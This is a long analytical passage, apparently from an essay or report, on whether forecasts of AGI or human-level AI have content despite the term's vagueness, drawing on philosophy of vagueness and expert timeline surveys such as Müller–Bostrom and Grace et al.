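Sloman came closest to saying that an unclear word makes a question unanswerable in a 2010 paper on consciousness. He argued that none of the usual labels for consciousness was fit for stating scientific questions or engineering goals, because nobody could tell whether the questions had been answered or the goals achieved. The objection to AI timelines applies the same reasoning to a different term. Sloman compared the two cases himself, noting that Alan Turing had called "intelligence" ill-defined in 1950.

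He also doubted that new definitions would help. Philosophers had introduced technical terms such as "phenomenal consciousness", but different writers used them in different ways. He thought people's intuitions about consciousness conflicted. Most people say that a sleeping person is unconscious, but many also say that someone having a frightening nightmare is conscious. He recommended replacing questions about consciousness with many questions about particular abilities.

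This argument is weaker when applied to human-level AI. Sloman complained that each new definition of consciousness relied on other ill-defined notions. A definition of human-level AI can avoid this by referring to things people can observe, such as whether a robot builds a ladder or whether a program does an accountant's work.

McDermott wrote a commentary on Sloman's paper before the journal printed it. In *What Does A Sloman Want?* (McDermott, 2009), he agreed that researchers could do little productive work on building conscious machines at that stage, and that "consciousness" covered many different capacities. He expected researchers to understand the differences much better after a lot of preliminary work. He had been less hopeful about "human-level intelligence" in 2007.

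Sloman and McDermott disagreed about whether researchers should clarify their concepts before designing intelligent agents. Sloman had written that researchers could not cope with the variety of possible minds until they had good concepts for describing and comparing requirements and designs. McDermott thought that trying to correct the terminology first "would be a complete waste of time". He pointed out that Sloman had said earlier in the same paper that scientists rarely know what they need to explain when they start an investigation.

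McDermott's point applies well to research, because researchers can start building something and decide later what to call it. It doesn't help forecasters much, since they need to define the standard when they make the forecast.

They also disagreed about tests. Sloman had suggested a new version of the Turing test for theories of the mind, in which a single robot design should be able to produce some robots that become convinced consciousness is a deep mystery and others that dismiss the idea as nonsense, as human philosophers do. McDermott called this clever but hoped Sloman didn't mean it seriously. He thought behavioural tests had distracted researchers ever since Turing. In his view, researchers who study what goes on inside the head don't need a test that looks only at behaviour to decide whether something is intelligent.

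He added that such tests "at best provide sufficient conditions". A machine that passes has the ability, but a machine that fails may have it too. If a forecast uses such a test for human-level AI, then human-level AI could arrive before a machine first passes the test, but no later. Forecasters can accept this if they say they are predicting when a machine will pass the test.

Other researchers have said that a question about the date of human-level AI has no answer, though neither Sloman nor McDermott says so in these papers. *What is Intelligence?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American AI society, on when such AI would arrive. "I do not consider this question to be answerable," Hayes replied, because he did not accept the common notion of human-level intelligence as meaningful. Two other AI researchers gave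 milder versions of this reply. William Uther did not think the term was well defined, and Alan Bundy did not think the concept was well formed.

### Passing on every dimension

An obvious reply to Sloman is that something with many dimensions can still have a threshold. To get a driving licence, a person may have to pass an eyesight check, a theory test and a practical test, and examiners can tell who has passed without ranking all drivers from worst to best. Human-level AI could similarly mean a machine that meets a chosen human standard on every ability in a list. Two machines could both qualify even if neither was better overall.

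This reply refutes the claim that human-level AI can have a definite threshold only if minds fall on a single scale. Once someone has fixed the list, the standards and the tests, a machine either passes every test or it doesn't. But the threshold has some odd consequences.

The date of arrival depends entirely on the last ability. Suppose AI systems reach the human standard on five abilities in 2020, 2024, 2027, 2036 and 2055, and later systems keep the abilities that earlier ones had. Human-level AI then arrives in 2055. Without the last ability on the list, the date would be 2036. Adding an ability to the list can postpone the date but never bring it forward.

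The probability of passing every test can also be much lower than the probability of passing any one of them. If each of five abilities independently has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the standard by 2040, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. It could be as high as 90 per cent if one discovery would deliver all five, and as low as 50 per cent if no two abilities ever fell short together. A forecaster therefore needs a view about how the abilities are connected as well as about each one.

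Choosing the human standard creates another problem. If the standard for each ability is the median adult, half of all adults fail each test. With ten unrelated abilities, only one adult in 1,024 would pass all ten tests. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but plenty of ordinary people would still fall short of "human level". A test of vision would exclude blind people, whose intelligence is certainly human. If the standard for each ability were the best person in the world at it, nobody would pass every test.

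A machine that passed on every ability would probably not resemble a person either. Coefficient Giving, an organisation that funds research on AI risks, argues that by the time a machine reaches roughly human-level performance at the last occupation on a list, it will probably be vastly better than humans at many or most of the others. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI authors described earlier, illustrated this with a spider chart, in which each spoke stands for an ability. The machine's outline can extend far beyond the human one on most spokes while falling short on the last.

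The "every dimension" definition may set an exact threshold that machines reach too late for many purposes. Sloman's list of tasks for a child-like robot includes feeding a baby. Under this definition, a machine that could do every office job but couldn't feed a baby would not count as human-level, although it could already have put many people out of work.

Müller and Bostrom asked only about "most" human professions, so their forecast dates did not depend on when machines would gain the last human ability. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* breaks the results down by the four groups they surveyed, and the median year for a 50 per cent chance was between 2040 and 2050 in every group. But very different machines could do "most" professions. Two machines might each do 60 per cent of professions, one mainly in offices and the other mainly in workshops, farms and hospitals, and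 have as few as 20 per cent of all professions in common. Two experts who both answered 2040 might have had different machines in mind, and their agreement about the year would not show this.

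## From "ill-defined" to "meaningless": the argument step by step

Hayes thought nobody could answer the question of when human-level AI will arrive, because he did not accept the notion behind it as meaningful. His reply leaves out the steps in between. Written out, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A forecast has content only if some outcomes would make it true and others would make it false.
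2. "AGI" has no agreed meaning.
3. Therefore, nothing that happens could settle whether a forecast of AGI has come true.
4. Therefore, a forecast of AGI has no content.

Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) comes close to defending all of this. Majumdar argues that absolute claims about AGI are "not false but undefined" until someone specifies which tasks the machine must do, how often each comes up, how to score its performance, and how much computing power, time and other resources it may use. Without a definition of "general", Majumdar writes, claims that ever-larger models will become general are "not even well-formed propositions". Majumdar thinks "human-level" doesn't help, because people differ too much in upbringing, schooling, culture and access to tools to provide a fixed standard.

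That is a good case for the premise that the term has no agreed meaning. It is less clear that the conclusions follow, because a statement can be true or false without being precise. "It will be hot in Madrid tomorrow" doesn't specify a temperature, but it would be false if it snowed.

### Does a forecast need a test?

The premise about true and false outcomes is easy to confuse with a stronger one, that a forecast has content only if people could find out whether it came true. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, held roughly this view of all factual statements. McCarthy's example of Mallory and Irvine is a problem for this view, because the claim that they reached the top of Everest would have content even if no evidence had survived.

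People who study AI forecasts have other reasons to want testable ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and tried to put predictions into testable form. They pointed out that the most important questions about AI, such as when someone will build it and whether it will be dangerous, concern its behaviour. They also hoped that if a prediction could be refuted by evidence, people with opposite opinions could eventually agree about it. But they said outright that they were not claiming that only testable predictions have meaning. Two years later, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, counted "every falsifiable statement about future AI" as a prediction, and added in a footnote that this was a choice of focus. Their restriction therefore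 doesn't support the claim that vague forecasts are meaningless.

Armstrong and Sotala also described prediction more broadly, as something that "constrains our expectation of the future". A forecast can do that without an exact test. Someone who believes that AGI, whatever they mean by the term, will arrive by 2035 should be surprised if the AI systems of 2035 are no better than today's.

A claim can also have a clear meaning but barely constrain expectations. Their example is Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can perform better than average in every circumstance. The argument allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it leaves the future almost as open as before, even though it seems at first to rule out AI.

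Armstrong and Sotala thought readers could often extract a testable claim from a loose one. For example, one author had predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and a reader would have to go through the paper carefully to work out what would count as one. They warned against choosing an interpretation that makes a favoured author look good or a disliked one look foolish, and accepted that the author might reject the interpretation.

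Armstrong and colleagues then assessed the predictions that Kurzweil had made for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They divided these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. In 531 assessments, the volunteers chose true 146 times, weakly true 82 times, weakly false 73 times and false 172 times, and could not classify the statement in the other 58. The volunteers therefore reached a verdict 89 per cent of the time, though about a third of those verdicts were "weak".

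Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself gave him 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 127 out of 147. The volunteers rated only 43 per cent true or weakly true. Generous judging probably explains part of the gap, and loose wording leaves more room for it. Still, most of Kurzweil's statements were definite enough for strangers to judge more than a decade later. Many were about particular uses of computers, so a forecast of AGI could be harder to judge.

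### Meaningless, unscorable, uninformative or false

People who call a forecast meaningless may have a milder complaint in mind. A forecast is meaningless if no outcome would count for or against it on any reading that the forecaster would accept. It is unscorable if it means something but the people judging it can't establish or agree on whether it came true. It is uninformative if it rules out very little, like a forecast that AGI will arrive between next year and 2500. It is false if the outcome contradicts it.

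Forecasters can make a forecast more likely to be right by making it less informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true. Someone who has forgotten which television channel shows the weather can call it "forty-something" and probably be right. A forecaster makes the same trade-off by widening the range of dates or by loosening the definition of AGI until almost any capable machine qualifies.

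A forecast cannot be both false and meaningless, so a critic who complains that researchers have been predicting human-level AI for decades and have always been wrong must think the predictions meant something.

### Five ways to lack an agreed meaning

When people say that "AGI" has no agreed meaning, they may be referring to any of five problems, which affect forecasts differently.

The term has borderline cases. Suppose AGI means a machine that can do almost every human job, and someone builds one that can do 93 per cent of them. No further test of the machine would show whether 93 per cent is "almost every". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an absolute borderline case. In a relative borderline case, a better method could give the answer, as when a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese calculates his body mass index. Absolute borderline cases make a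 forecast unscorable only if the machine that arrives is one of them. The forecast could still be scored if the best machine could do 20 per cent of jobs, or all of them.

The term also has several distinct meanings. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found the same problem with "singularity". Some writers use it for the arrival of superintelligent machines, usually presented as a threat, and others for people becoming superintelligent by merging with technology, usually presented as a triumph. Journalists have confused the two. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion over whether AGI is near, or already here, to people using different definitions without saying so. A forecast that uses such a term can't be scored until the forecaster explains which meaning they intended, but then it can be scored like any other. The forecaster can't settle borderline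 cases this way. Someone who predicted that AI would do "almost every job", for example, probably never had an exact percentage in mind.

Sloman objected that minds differ along many dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives a simpler case, in which two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and it may be impossible to say that either is redder. A machine with very uneven abilities may be just as hard to compare with a person, and if so, a forecast that it will be "human-level" could not be scored. A machine better than people at everything would not raise this problem.

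Meanings also change over time. Eden observes that textbooks define AI indirectly, through the problems that people consider difficult but solvable when the book appears. That set of problems has grown. In the 1970s most experts thought it would be a long time before a program played chess or *Jeopardy!* competently. Eden thinks this shift in meaning weakens our ability to assess the risks of AI. Like McDermott's changing mileposts, it can also lead people to judge an old forecast by a new standard, which is a mistake in scoring rather than in the forecast itself.

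Finally, people may agree on every fact and still disagree about the word because they value different things. Philosophers call such concepts contested. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls that when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but not about whether it counted as general intelligence. That doesn't by itself show that values caused the dispute, since the two sides could have started from different definitions. But some people do have a stake in the answer. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay, points out that AI companies have promised AGI within a few years and have "enormous incentives" to declare that they have built it. Where values or interests divide people, each side can score a forecast by its own standard, but no score will satisfy everyone.

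None of these problems is enough to make a forecast meaningless. A forecast is meaningless if the forecaster has no standard in mind and would reject any that others proposed. For example, an executive might announce that AGI is coming, dismiss every test that others suggest, and offer no alternative. Nothing that happened could then confirm or contradict the announcement. But other people could still make meaningful forecasts about AGI, because the fault would be in how the executive used the word.

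### Truth without exact boundaries

The step from "no agreed meaning" to "nothing could settle it" would also apply to many ordinary words that have no exact boundaries, such as "heap", "old" and "bald". In the sorites paradox, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Applying this repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains are not a heap.

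One response is to say that vague words are incoherent or don't apply to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most drastic response. Most philosophers who work on the problem look for another, partly because people use vague words successfully all the time. For example, a man with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line.

Supervaluationism, a theory that Kit Fine and others developed, builds on cases like this. A precisification is one admissible way of making a vague term exact, such as defining "bald" as having fewer than 5,000 hairs. Supervaluationists hold that a statement is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Fine reasoned that making a sentence more precise should not change a truth-value it already has. A vague sentence can become true or false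 depending on how one makes it precise, so it must have been neither to begin with.

To apply this to AGI, suppose there are three reasonable definitions, and that machines meet the loosest in 2031, a stricter one in 2043 and the strictest in 2058. The forecast "AGI by 2030" is then false because it is false on all three definitions, and "AGI by 2060" is true because it is true on all three. "AGI by 2045" is true on the first two and false on the strictest, so it is neither true nor false. The term is equally vague in each forecast, yet two of the three have a definite outcome, so it is wrong to say that nothing could settle a forecast of AGI.

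The final step of the argument, from "unsettled" to "no content", also fails. Although "AGI by 2045" turned out neither true nor false, it would have been true if machines had met all three definitions by then, and false if they had met none. Similarly, a bet on a football match puts money at risk when it is made, even if the match is later abandoned and the bookmaker returns the stakes.

The main rival theory, epistemicism, treats vagueness as ignorance. It holds that a collection becomes a heap at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can discover the number. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that the boundary depends on how people use the word, in a way too complicated for us to trace. On this view, "AGI by 2045" is either true or false, though nobody can score it. Many people find it hard to believe that rough habits of speech could set such an exact boundary. It is even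 harder to believe for "AGI", a term less than thirty years old that different groups use in different ways. But if epistemicists are right, AGI forecasts have content whatever date they name.

Supervaluationism has its own implausible consequence. In the invented history above, "AGI arrived in 2031, in 2043 or in 2058" is true on every definition. But "AGI arrived in 2031" is not true, and neither is the same claim about 2043 or 2058. An "or" statement can therefore be true even though none of its parts is, which critics regard as a good reason to reject the theory. Rosanna Keefe defends the theory and accepts this consequence because she thinks supervaluationism does better overall than its competitors.

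If the theory is right, "In which year did AGI arrive?" may have no true answer even when everyone agrees that it has arrived, though "Had it arrived by 2060?" can still have one. This is a reason to prefer forecasts that give probabilities for several deadlines over those that name a single year.

Supervaluationists also have to say which definitions are admissible, and that is itself vague. A single extreme definition can make a forecast neither true nor false, even if all the other definitions agree. Suppose someone insists that AGI must outperform the best human at every task, and no machine has done so by 2060. "AGI by 2060" is then not true on every definition unless this one is excluded. Anyone who wants a *human* level has a fairly good reason to exclude it, since no human meets the standard.

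"AGI" may be ambiguous rather than vague. The philosopher David Lewis treated vagueness as an extreme form of ambiguity, in which many exact concepts share one word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye objected that a sentence that would be true under every interpretation isn't true until someone interprets it. The objection makes little practical difference to forecasts. If two people bet on AGI by 2060 without agreeing on a definition, and machines by then meet every definition either of them could have meant, they will know who has won.

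*AGI is not a milestone* raises a more practical difficulty, that we won't know when someone has built AGI. The builders of the first atomic bomb knew they had succeeded when it exploded, but the essay argues that AGI has no comparable sign. People call AGI important because of its expected effects, but those effects depend on how businesses and governments adopt the technology over decades, so we could only decide in retrospect whether a particular system had been AGI. If so, forecasts would take a long time to score, but they could still have outcomes, just as a recession has a beginning even though economists often identify it months later.

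### An invented example with probabilities

The same approach works in advance, when forecasters have only probabilities. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the reader of an "AGI" forecast can't tell which of three definitions the forecaster had in mind, so they give each the same weight. For each definition, the arrival date follows a normal distribution, or bell-shaped curve. Its standard deviation measures how spread out the dates are, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

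| Definition | Mean arrival date | Standard deviation | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2032 | 6 years | 0.91 | above 0.99 |
| Middle | 2040 | 10 years | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| Strict | 2060 | 25 years | 0.21 | 0.945 |

On the loose definition, for example, 2040 is 8 years after the mean of 2032. With a standard deviation of 6 years, that is about 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a 91 per cent chance by 2040 under a normal distribution.

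Whether AGI is likely by 2040 depends on the definition, since it is very likely on one reading and unlikely on another. The definition hardly matters for 2100, because the probability is at least 0.94 on all three. A company choosing a five-year strategy might need to know which definition the forecaster meant, but someone who only wanted to know whether AGI was likely this century would not.

One can also calculate how much of the reader's uncertainty comes from the definition. The usual measure is variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If T is the arrival date and D is the definition, then:

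Var(T) = E[Var(T|D)] + Var(E[T|D])

The first term on the right is the average variance within the definitions. The three variances are 36, 100 and 625, which average about 254. The second term is the variance between the definitions' mean dates. These dates differ from the overall mean of 2044 by 12, 4 and 16 years, and the squares of those differences, 144, 16 and 256, average about 139. The total variance is therefore about 392, and the definition accounts for 139 of it, or about 35 per cent. The other 65 per cent is uncertainty about when machines will be able to do particular things, and it would remain, on average, after the forecaster explained what "AGI" meant.

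Learning the definition reduces the reader's uncertainty only on average. Beforehand, the reader's standard deviation is about 20 years, the square root of 392. It falls to 6 years if the forecaster had the loose definition in mind and to 10 with the middle one, but it rises to 25 with the strict one. In that last case, the reader knows exactly what is being forecast but is less certain about the date. This is expected, because the reader had been giving two-thirds of the weight to definitions with much narrower ranges.

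The figure of 35 per cent depends on the invented numbers. If the means stayed the same but every standard deviation were 5 years, the definition would account for about 85 per cent of the variance. If the three means were identical, it would account for none. The normal curve is also a simplification, because it puts some probability on years that have already passed and none on "never". A forecaster who thought AGI might never arrive could not use this formula, but could still compare the chances of AGI arriving by particular deadlines.

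The calculation also treats the definition as a fact that the reader doesn't know. That is reasonable if the forecaster had one of the three definitions in mind, and the reader can then average the chances for 2040 to get 0.54. But if the forecaster had no particular definition in mind, 0.54 isn't the probability of any event, and it would be better to report all three chances separately. An epistemicist might still accept the average, because they believe the word has a correct definition that nobody can identify.

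Disagreement between experts can similarly be divided into differences over what they are forecasting and over when it will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, concludes that unclear definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about timelines. It reports that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. It does not estimate what percentage of the disagreement comes from definitions.

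### If AI passes the thresholds in quick succession

The choice of definition would matter much less if machines met all the reasonable definitions at about the same time. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested that they might. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to match a typical human in "most" professions. Muehlhauser's more exact version must be able to do 95 per cent of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, each at least as well as a paid worker of median skill, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

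Muehlhauser then showed how the numbers depend on the purpose. Someone interested in the job market might ask when a machine could do the work of 70 per cent of occupations, with a year of training and at the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask when a machine could match the top tenth of workers, at any cost, in just a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation. He complained that forecasters rarely defined their target so exactly and might have been predicting "radically different things".

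But he also thought that AI might seem to "woosh" past most such thresholds, because a machine that had only just caught up with humans in the last occupation would already be far ahead in many others. He allowed for an exception if the abilities most relevant to improving AI were among the last to reach human level, though he thought rapid progress was possible even then.

The exception suggests why the thresholds might be reached close together. If machines become good at AI research before they become good at everything else, they could speed up work on the abilities they still lack. With uneven abilities alone, a machine could pass human level at one task decades before another, in which case definitions that include different tasks would give very different dates.

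Suppose the thresholds do come close together, and the three definitions have mean dates of 2040, 2041 and 2042, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. The choice of definition would then account for only 0.3 per cent of the variance in the forecast dates. Forecasters could stop arguing about the definition, but they would still be very unsure of the date. Muehlhauser himself gave a 70 per cent chance that HLMI was between 10 and 120 years away, and called that estimate unstable.

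There are signs that research ability will not come last. Sarma and colleagues note that in February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". But a model can help its makers without speeding up their work enough to bring all the other thresholds close together. Progress might still have to wait for new chips, experiments or data. Muehlhauser cites Katja Grace's argument for a slow passage through the human range. Chess is an example, since a program first beat a human in a tournament in 1967 and Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later.

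Cost could also cause the thresholds to be met years apart. Muehlhauser's main definition allows a machine to cost 10,000 times as much as a worker, while his version for the job market requires it to cost the same. If running costs halved every year, a machine at the first limit would take a little over 13 years to reach the second, even if its abilities never changed. If costs fell tenfold every year, it would take four years.

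Definitions that depend on what happens in the world could be met even further apart in time. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that useful products able to automate most tasks may arrive at "vastly different times in different sectors or jobs". In its example, if society does not allow an AI to run large experiments on people, the AI cannot do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is. A definition that required it to do the whole job might not be met until decades after a laboratory test showed that it had the necessary skills, or might never be met.

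Muehlhauser's suggestion therefore works best for definitions that differ only in which abilities they require, and only if progress in AI research quickly spreads to the other abilities. Surveyed AI researchers do not seem to expect such a quick spread, since their median dates for two definitions have been decades apart.

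## How far the dates move when the definition changes

Nilsson's 2005 employment test let forecasters predict human-level AI without first settling what intelligence is. They could ask when machines would be able to do a given share of the jobs people do for pay. Several later surveys of AI researchers also asked about paid work, but each used a single point on Nilsson's scale, such as "most" professions or "every" task. Their results show how much forecast dates vary, both between definitions and under the same definition.

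### Surveys before 2012

The earliest surveys are out of date because nobody who answered them had seen a modern language model. They are still useful for comparing the answers to different questions.

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported one of the first polls of this kind in 1973. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with "intelligence at adult human level". According to Müller and Bostrom, who collected earlier polls, 17 per cent answered 20 years, 19 per cent 50 years and 25 per cent more than 50 years. Michie specified adult intelligence but not which abilities count towards it.

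In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original summer project voted on when machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The wording came almost directly from the project's 1955 proposal. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent chose "never", another 41 per cent chose more than 50 years, and 19 per cent chose something sooner.

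Another question asked when people would understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of 89 voters, 21 per cent chose "never" and 49 per cent expected it within 50 years. One reason for the difference is that people might know how to build something decades before they build it. Another is that "every other aspect" is a very demanding phrase. Someone who thought that machines would match people at everything except, say, a sense of humour would have to answer "never".

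For *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) asked 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference about separate milestones. Most expected human-level AI within the next few decades. The group saw a 50 per cent chance that AI would pass the school exams of a nine-year-old by 2030, pass a Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045. The choice of milestone therefore moved the date by up to 15 years.

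The participants also disagreed strongly about when the milestones would come and in what order. A better definition of "human-level" would not settle whether a machine will pass a Turing test before it does Nobel-level research, because that is a disagreement about how AI will develop.

### How Müller and Bostrom replaced "human-level"

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the term "human-level intelligence" because they considered it "a rather elusive notion that generates resistance" and doubted that intelligence could be measured along a single dimension. They also avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", because those words would associate the questionnaire with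 particular groups or opinions.

One expert still objected that they could not say what a "typical human" was, although Müller and Bostrom persuaded them to answer anyway. The two later thought it might have been better to explain "most", which could refer to most professions or to the professions that most working people do. If 20 of a country's 100 professions employed four-fifths of all workers, a machine that mastered only those 20 would meet the second reading but fall far short of the first.

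Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2040, both for the whole sample and for the 72 respondents from two AGI conferences, while the medians of the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050. As *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* points out, the AGI researchers were also the most likely to reply. About 65 per cent did, compared with 10 per cent of the Greek AI association, so the overall median leans towards their view.

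The dates also depend on how Müller and Bostrom summarised the answers. For the 90 per cent question, they reported a median of 2075, which left out the 28 people who ticked "never". If they had counted "never" as later than any date, the median would have been at about the 60th percentile of the years people named, which is probably later than 2075. For the 50 per cent question, the average answer was 2081, 41 years after the median, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pull an average up.

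It is unclear whether the new definition changed people's forecasts. A year or two earlier, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had asked 35 people at another conference about "human-level machine intelligence" without defining it, and the median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2050. That matches the median for two of the four groups who read the definition of HLMI, and is ten years later than the overall median. The samples were small and drew on different people, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that respondents needed a definition to make a forecast.

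These results are also a poor guide to what experts think today, because they record the views some experts held more than thirteen years ago.

### Later definitions of HLMI

Later surveys defined HLMI more exactly, but in different ways. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Its definition required HLMI to do every task, not just most professions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave its main sample a third definition, this time of "human-level machine intelligence", also shortened to HLMI. The table compares these definitions with full automation of labour (FAOL), which Grace and her colleagues also asked about in the first of these surveys.

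| Target | Share of work | Human standard | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | None stated |
| HLMI, *Forecasting AI Progress* | More than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 | None stated |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers |

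The 2019 definition deals with several of the problems that critics raise. It takes its list of tasks from O\*NET, an American database of occupations, and gives a percentage instead of "almost all". It also fixes the human standard at 2019, so if accountants become much better at their work by using AI, a machine still has to beat only the accountants of 2019. Machines can meet the definition "collectively", with one kind doing legal research and another laying bricks, so it doesn't require a single general machine.

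Readers easily confuse these targets. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues compare HLMI with FAOL but describe the results of Grace's survey in Müller and Bostrom's wording. A reader would conclude that researchers expected machines to be able to do "most" professions by 2047, when the survey question was about every task.

### Every task and every occupation

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues carried out the largest survey so far, with 2,778 researchers. They defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They defined FAOL as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines can do each occupation without human help, better and more cheaply than the people who work in it.

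Both definitions excluded aspects of the work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. Grace had asked almost the same two questions in 2016 and 2022, so there are three sets of answers to compare.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
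| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50 per cent in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. These years are often loosely called the median forecasts. They are 69 years apart, and counted from 2023, FAOL was nearly four times as far away as HLMI. The gap was larger in the earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

The researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but their 50% date for FAOL was in the next century. This gap is strange because the two targets are nearly the same. An accountant's job consists of tasks such as checking invoices, advising clients and deciding what to do next. If machines could do every one of those tasks better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what would be left of the job. FAOL should therefore arrive with HLMI or soon after it.

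Grace and colleagues gave most questions to random subsets of the sample, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. But large random groups from the same population should hold similar views on average, so the difference in their answers probably comes from the questions.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause. One of their suggestions is that some respondents took FAOL to mean the actual replacement of workers, which laws, unions and habit could delay for decades. But both definitions in the questionnaire rule out that reading with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the one for FAOL adds that it is enough if "machines could be built" to do the work.

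Even so, Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which is a mistake about the survey. Language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers list "conflated distinct concepts" among the errors they had to correct. Their mistake about FAOL makes Grace's suggestion more plausible, since a respondent hurrying through a questionnaire could easily misread the definition in the same way.

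The questions also had different introductions, and only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who feared a world war or a ban on AI research could therefore have allowed for it in a forecast of FAOL but not of HLMI. Respondents would have to be very pessimistic for this difference to produce a gap of 69 years.

Respondents also answered the FAOL question only after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. A person who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a typical task. If so, the HLMI answers may be too early, because "every task" includes the hardest ones.

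Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated give this only limited support. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56 and management with 49. Some jobs in these categories, such as surgeon and laboratory scientist, involve working with the hands, but the building trades were not among the top five categories.

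The 69-year gap is therefore mainly evidence that researchers' answers are unstable. Vague wording does not explain the gap well, because both definitions are fairly exact and describe almost the same machines. The gap also does not show that researchers expect a 69-year wait between machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job. A survey could help show what they believe by giving the same people both definitions side by side and asking them to explain any difference in their dates.

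This result complicates the objection that vague definitions make forecasts meaningless. The survey replaced "human-level AI" with a written standard, as critics of vague terms ask, but respondents still seem to have forecast whatever the question brought to mind.

### Different dates for the same definition

Answers also moved a long way when the definition stayed the same. As described earlier, respondents put HLMI 17 years away if asked for years and 34 years away if asked for probabilities. News about AI moved forecasts too. The HLMI forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and within about fourteen months the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL forecast moved 48 years earlier.

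The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but that doesn't explain the change. Where Grace and colleagues checked, researchers from the original two venues gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

Forecasts also differed among researchers who had read the same definition. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from the rest of the world. Years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference. Most researchers seemed to know that opinions varied. When asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 46 per cent said "a moderate amount" and 10 per cent said "a lot".

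Forecasts of narrower achievements changed less between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Both surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, such as transcribing speech in a noisy room or beating professional testers at Atari games. On average, the forecast dates for these tasks moved earlier by only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This may be because people find it easier to imagine a particular task than "every task". But respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates also had less room to move.

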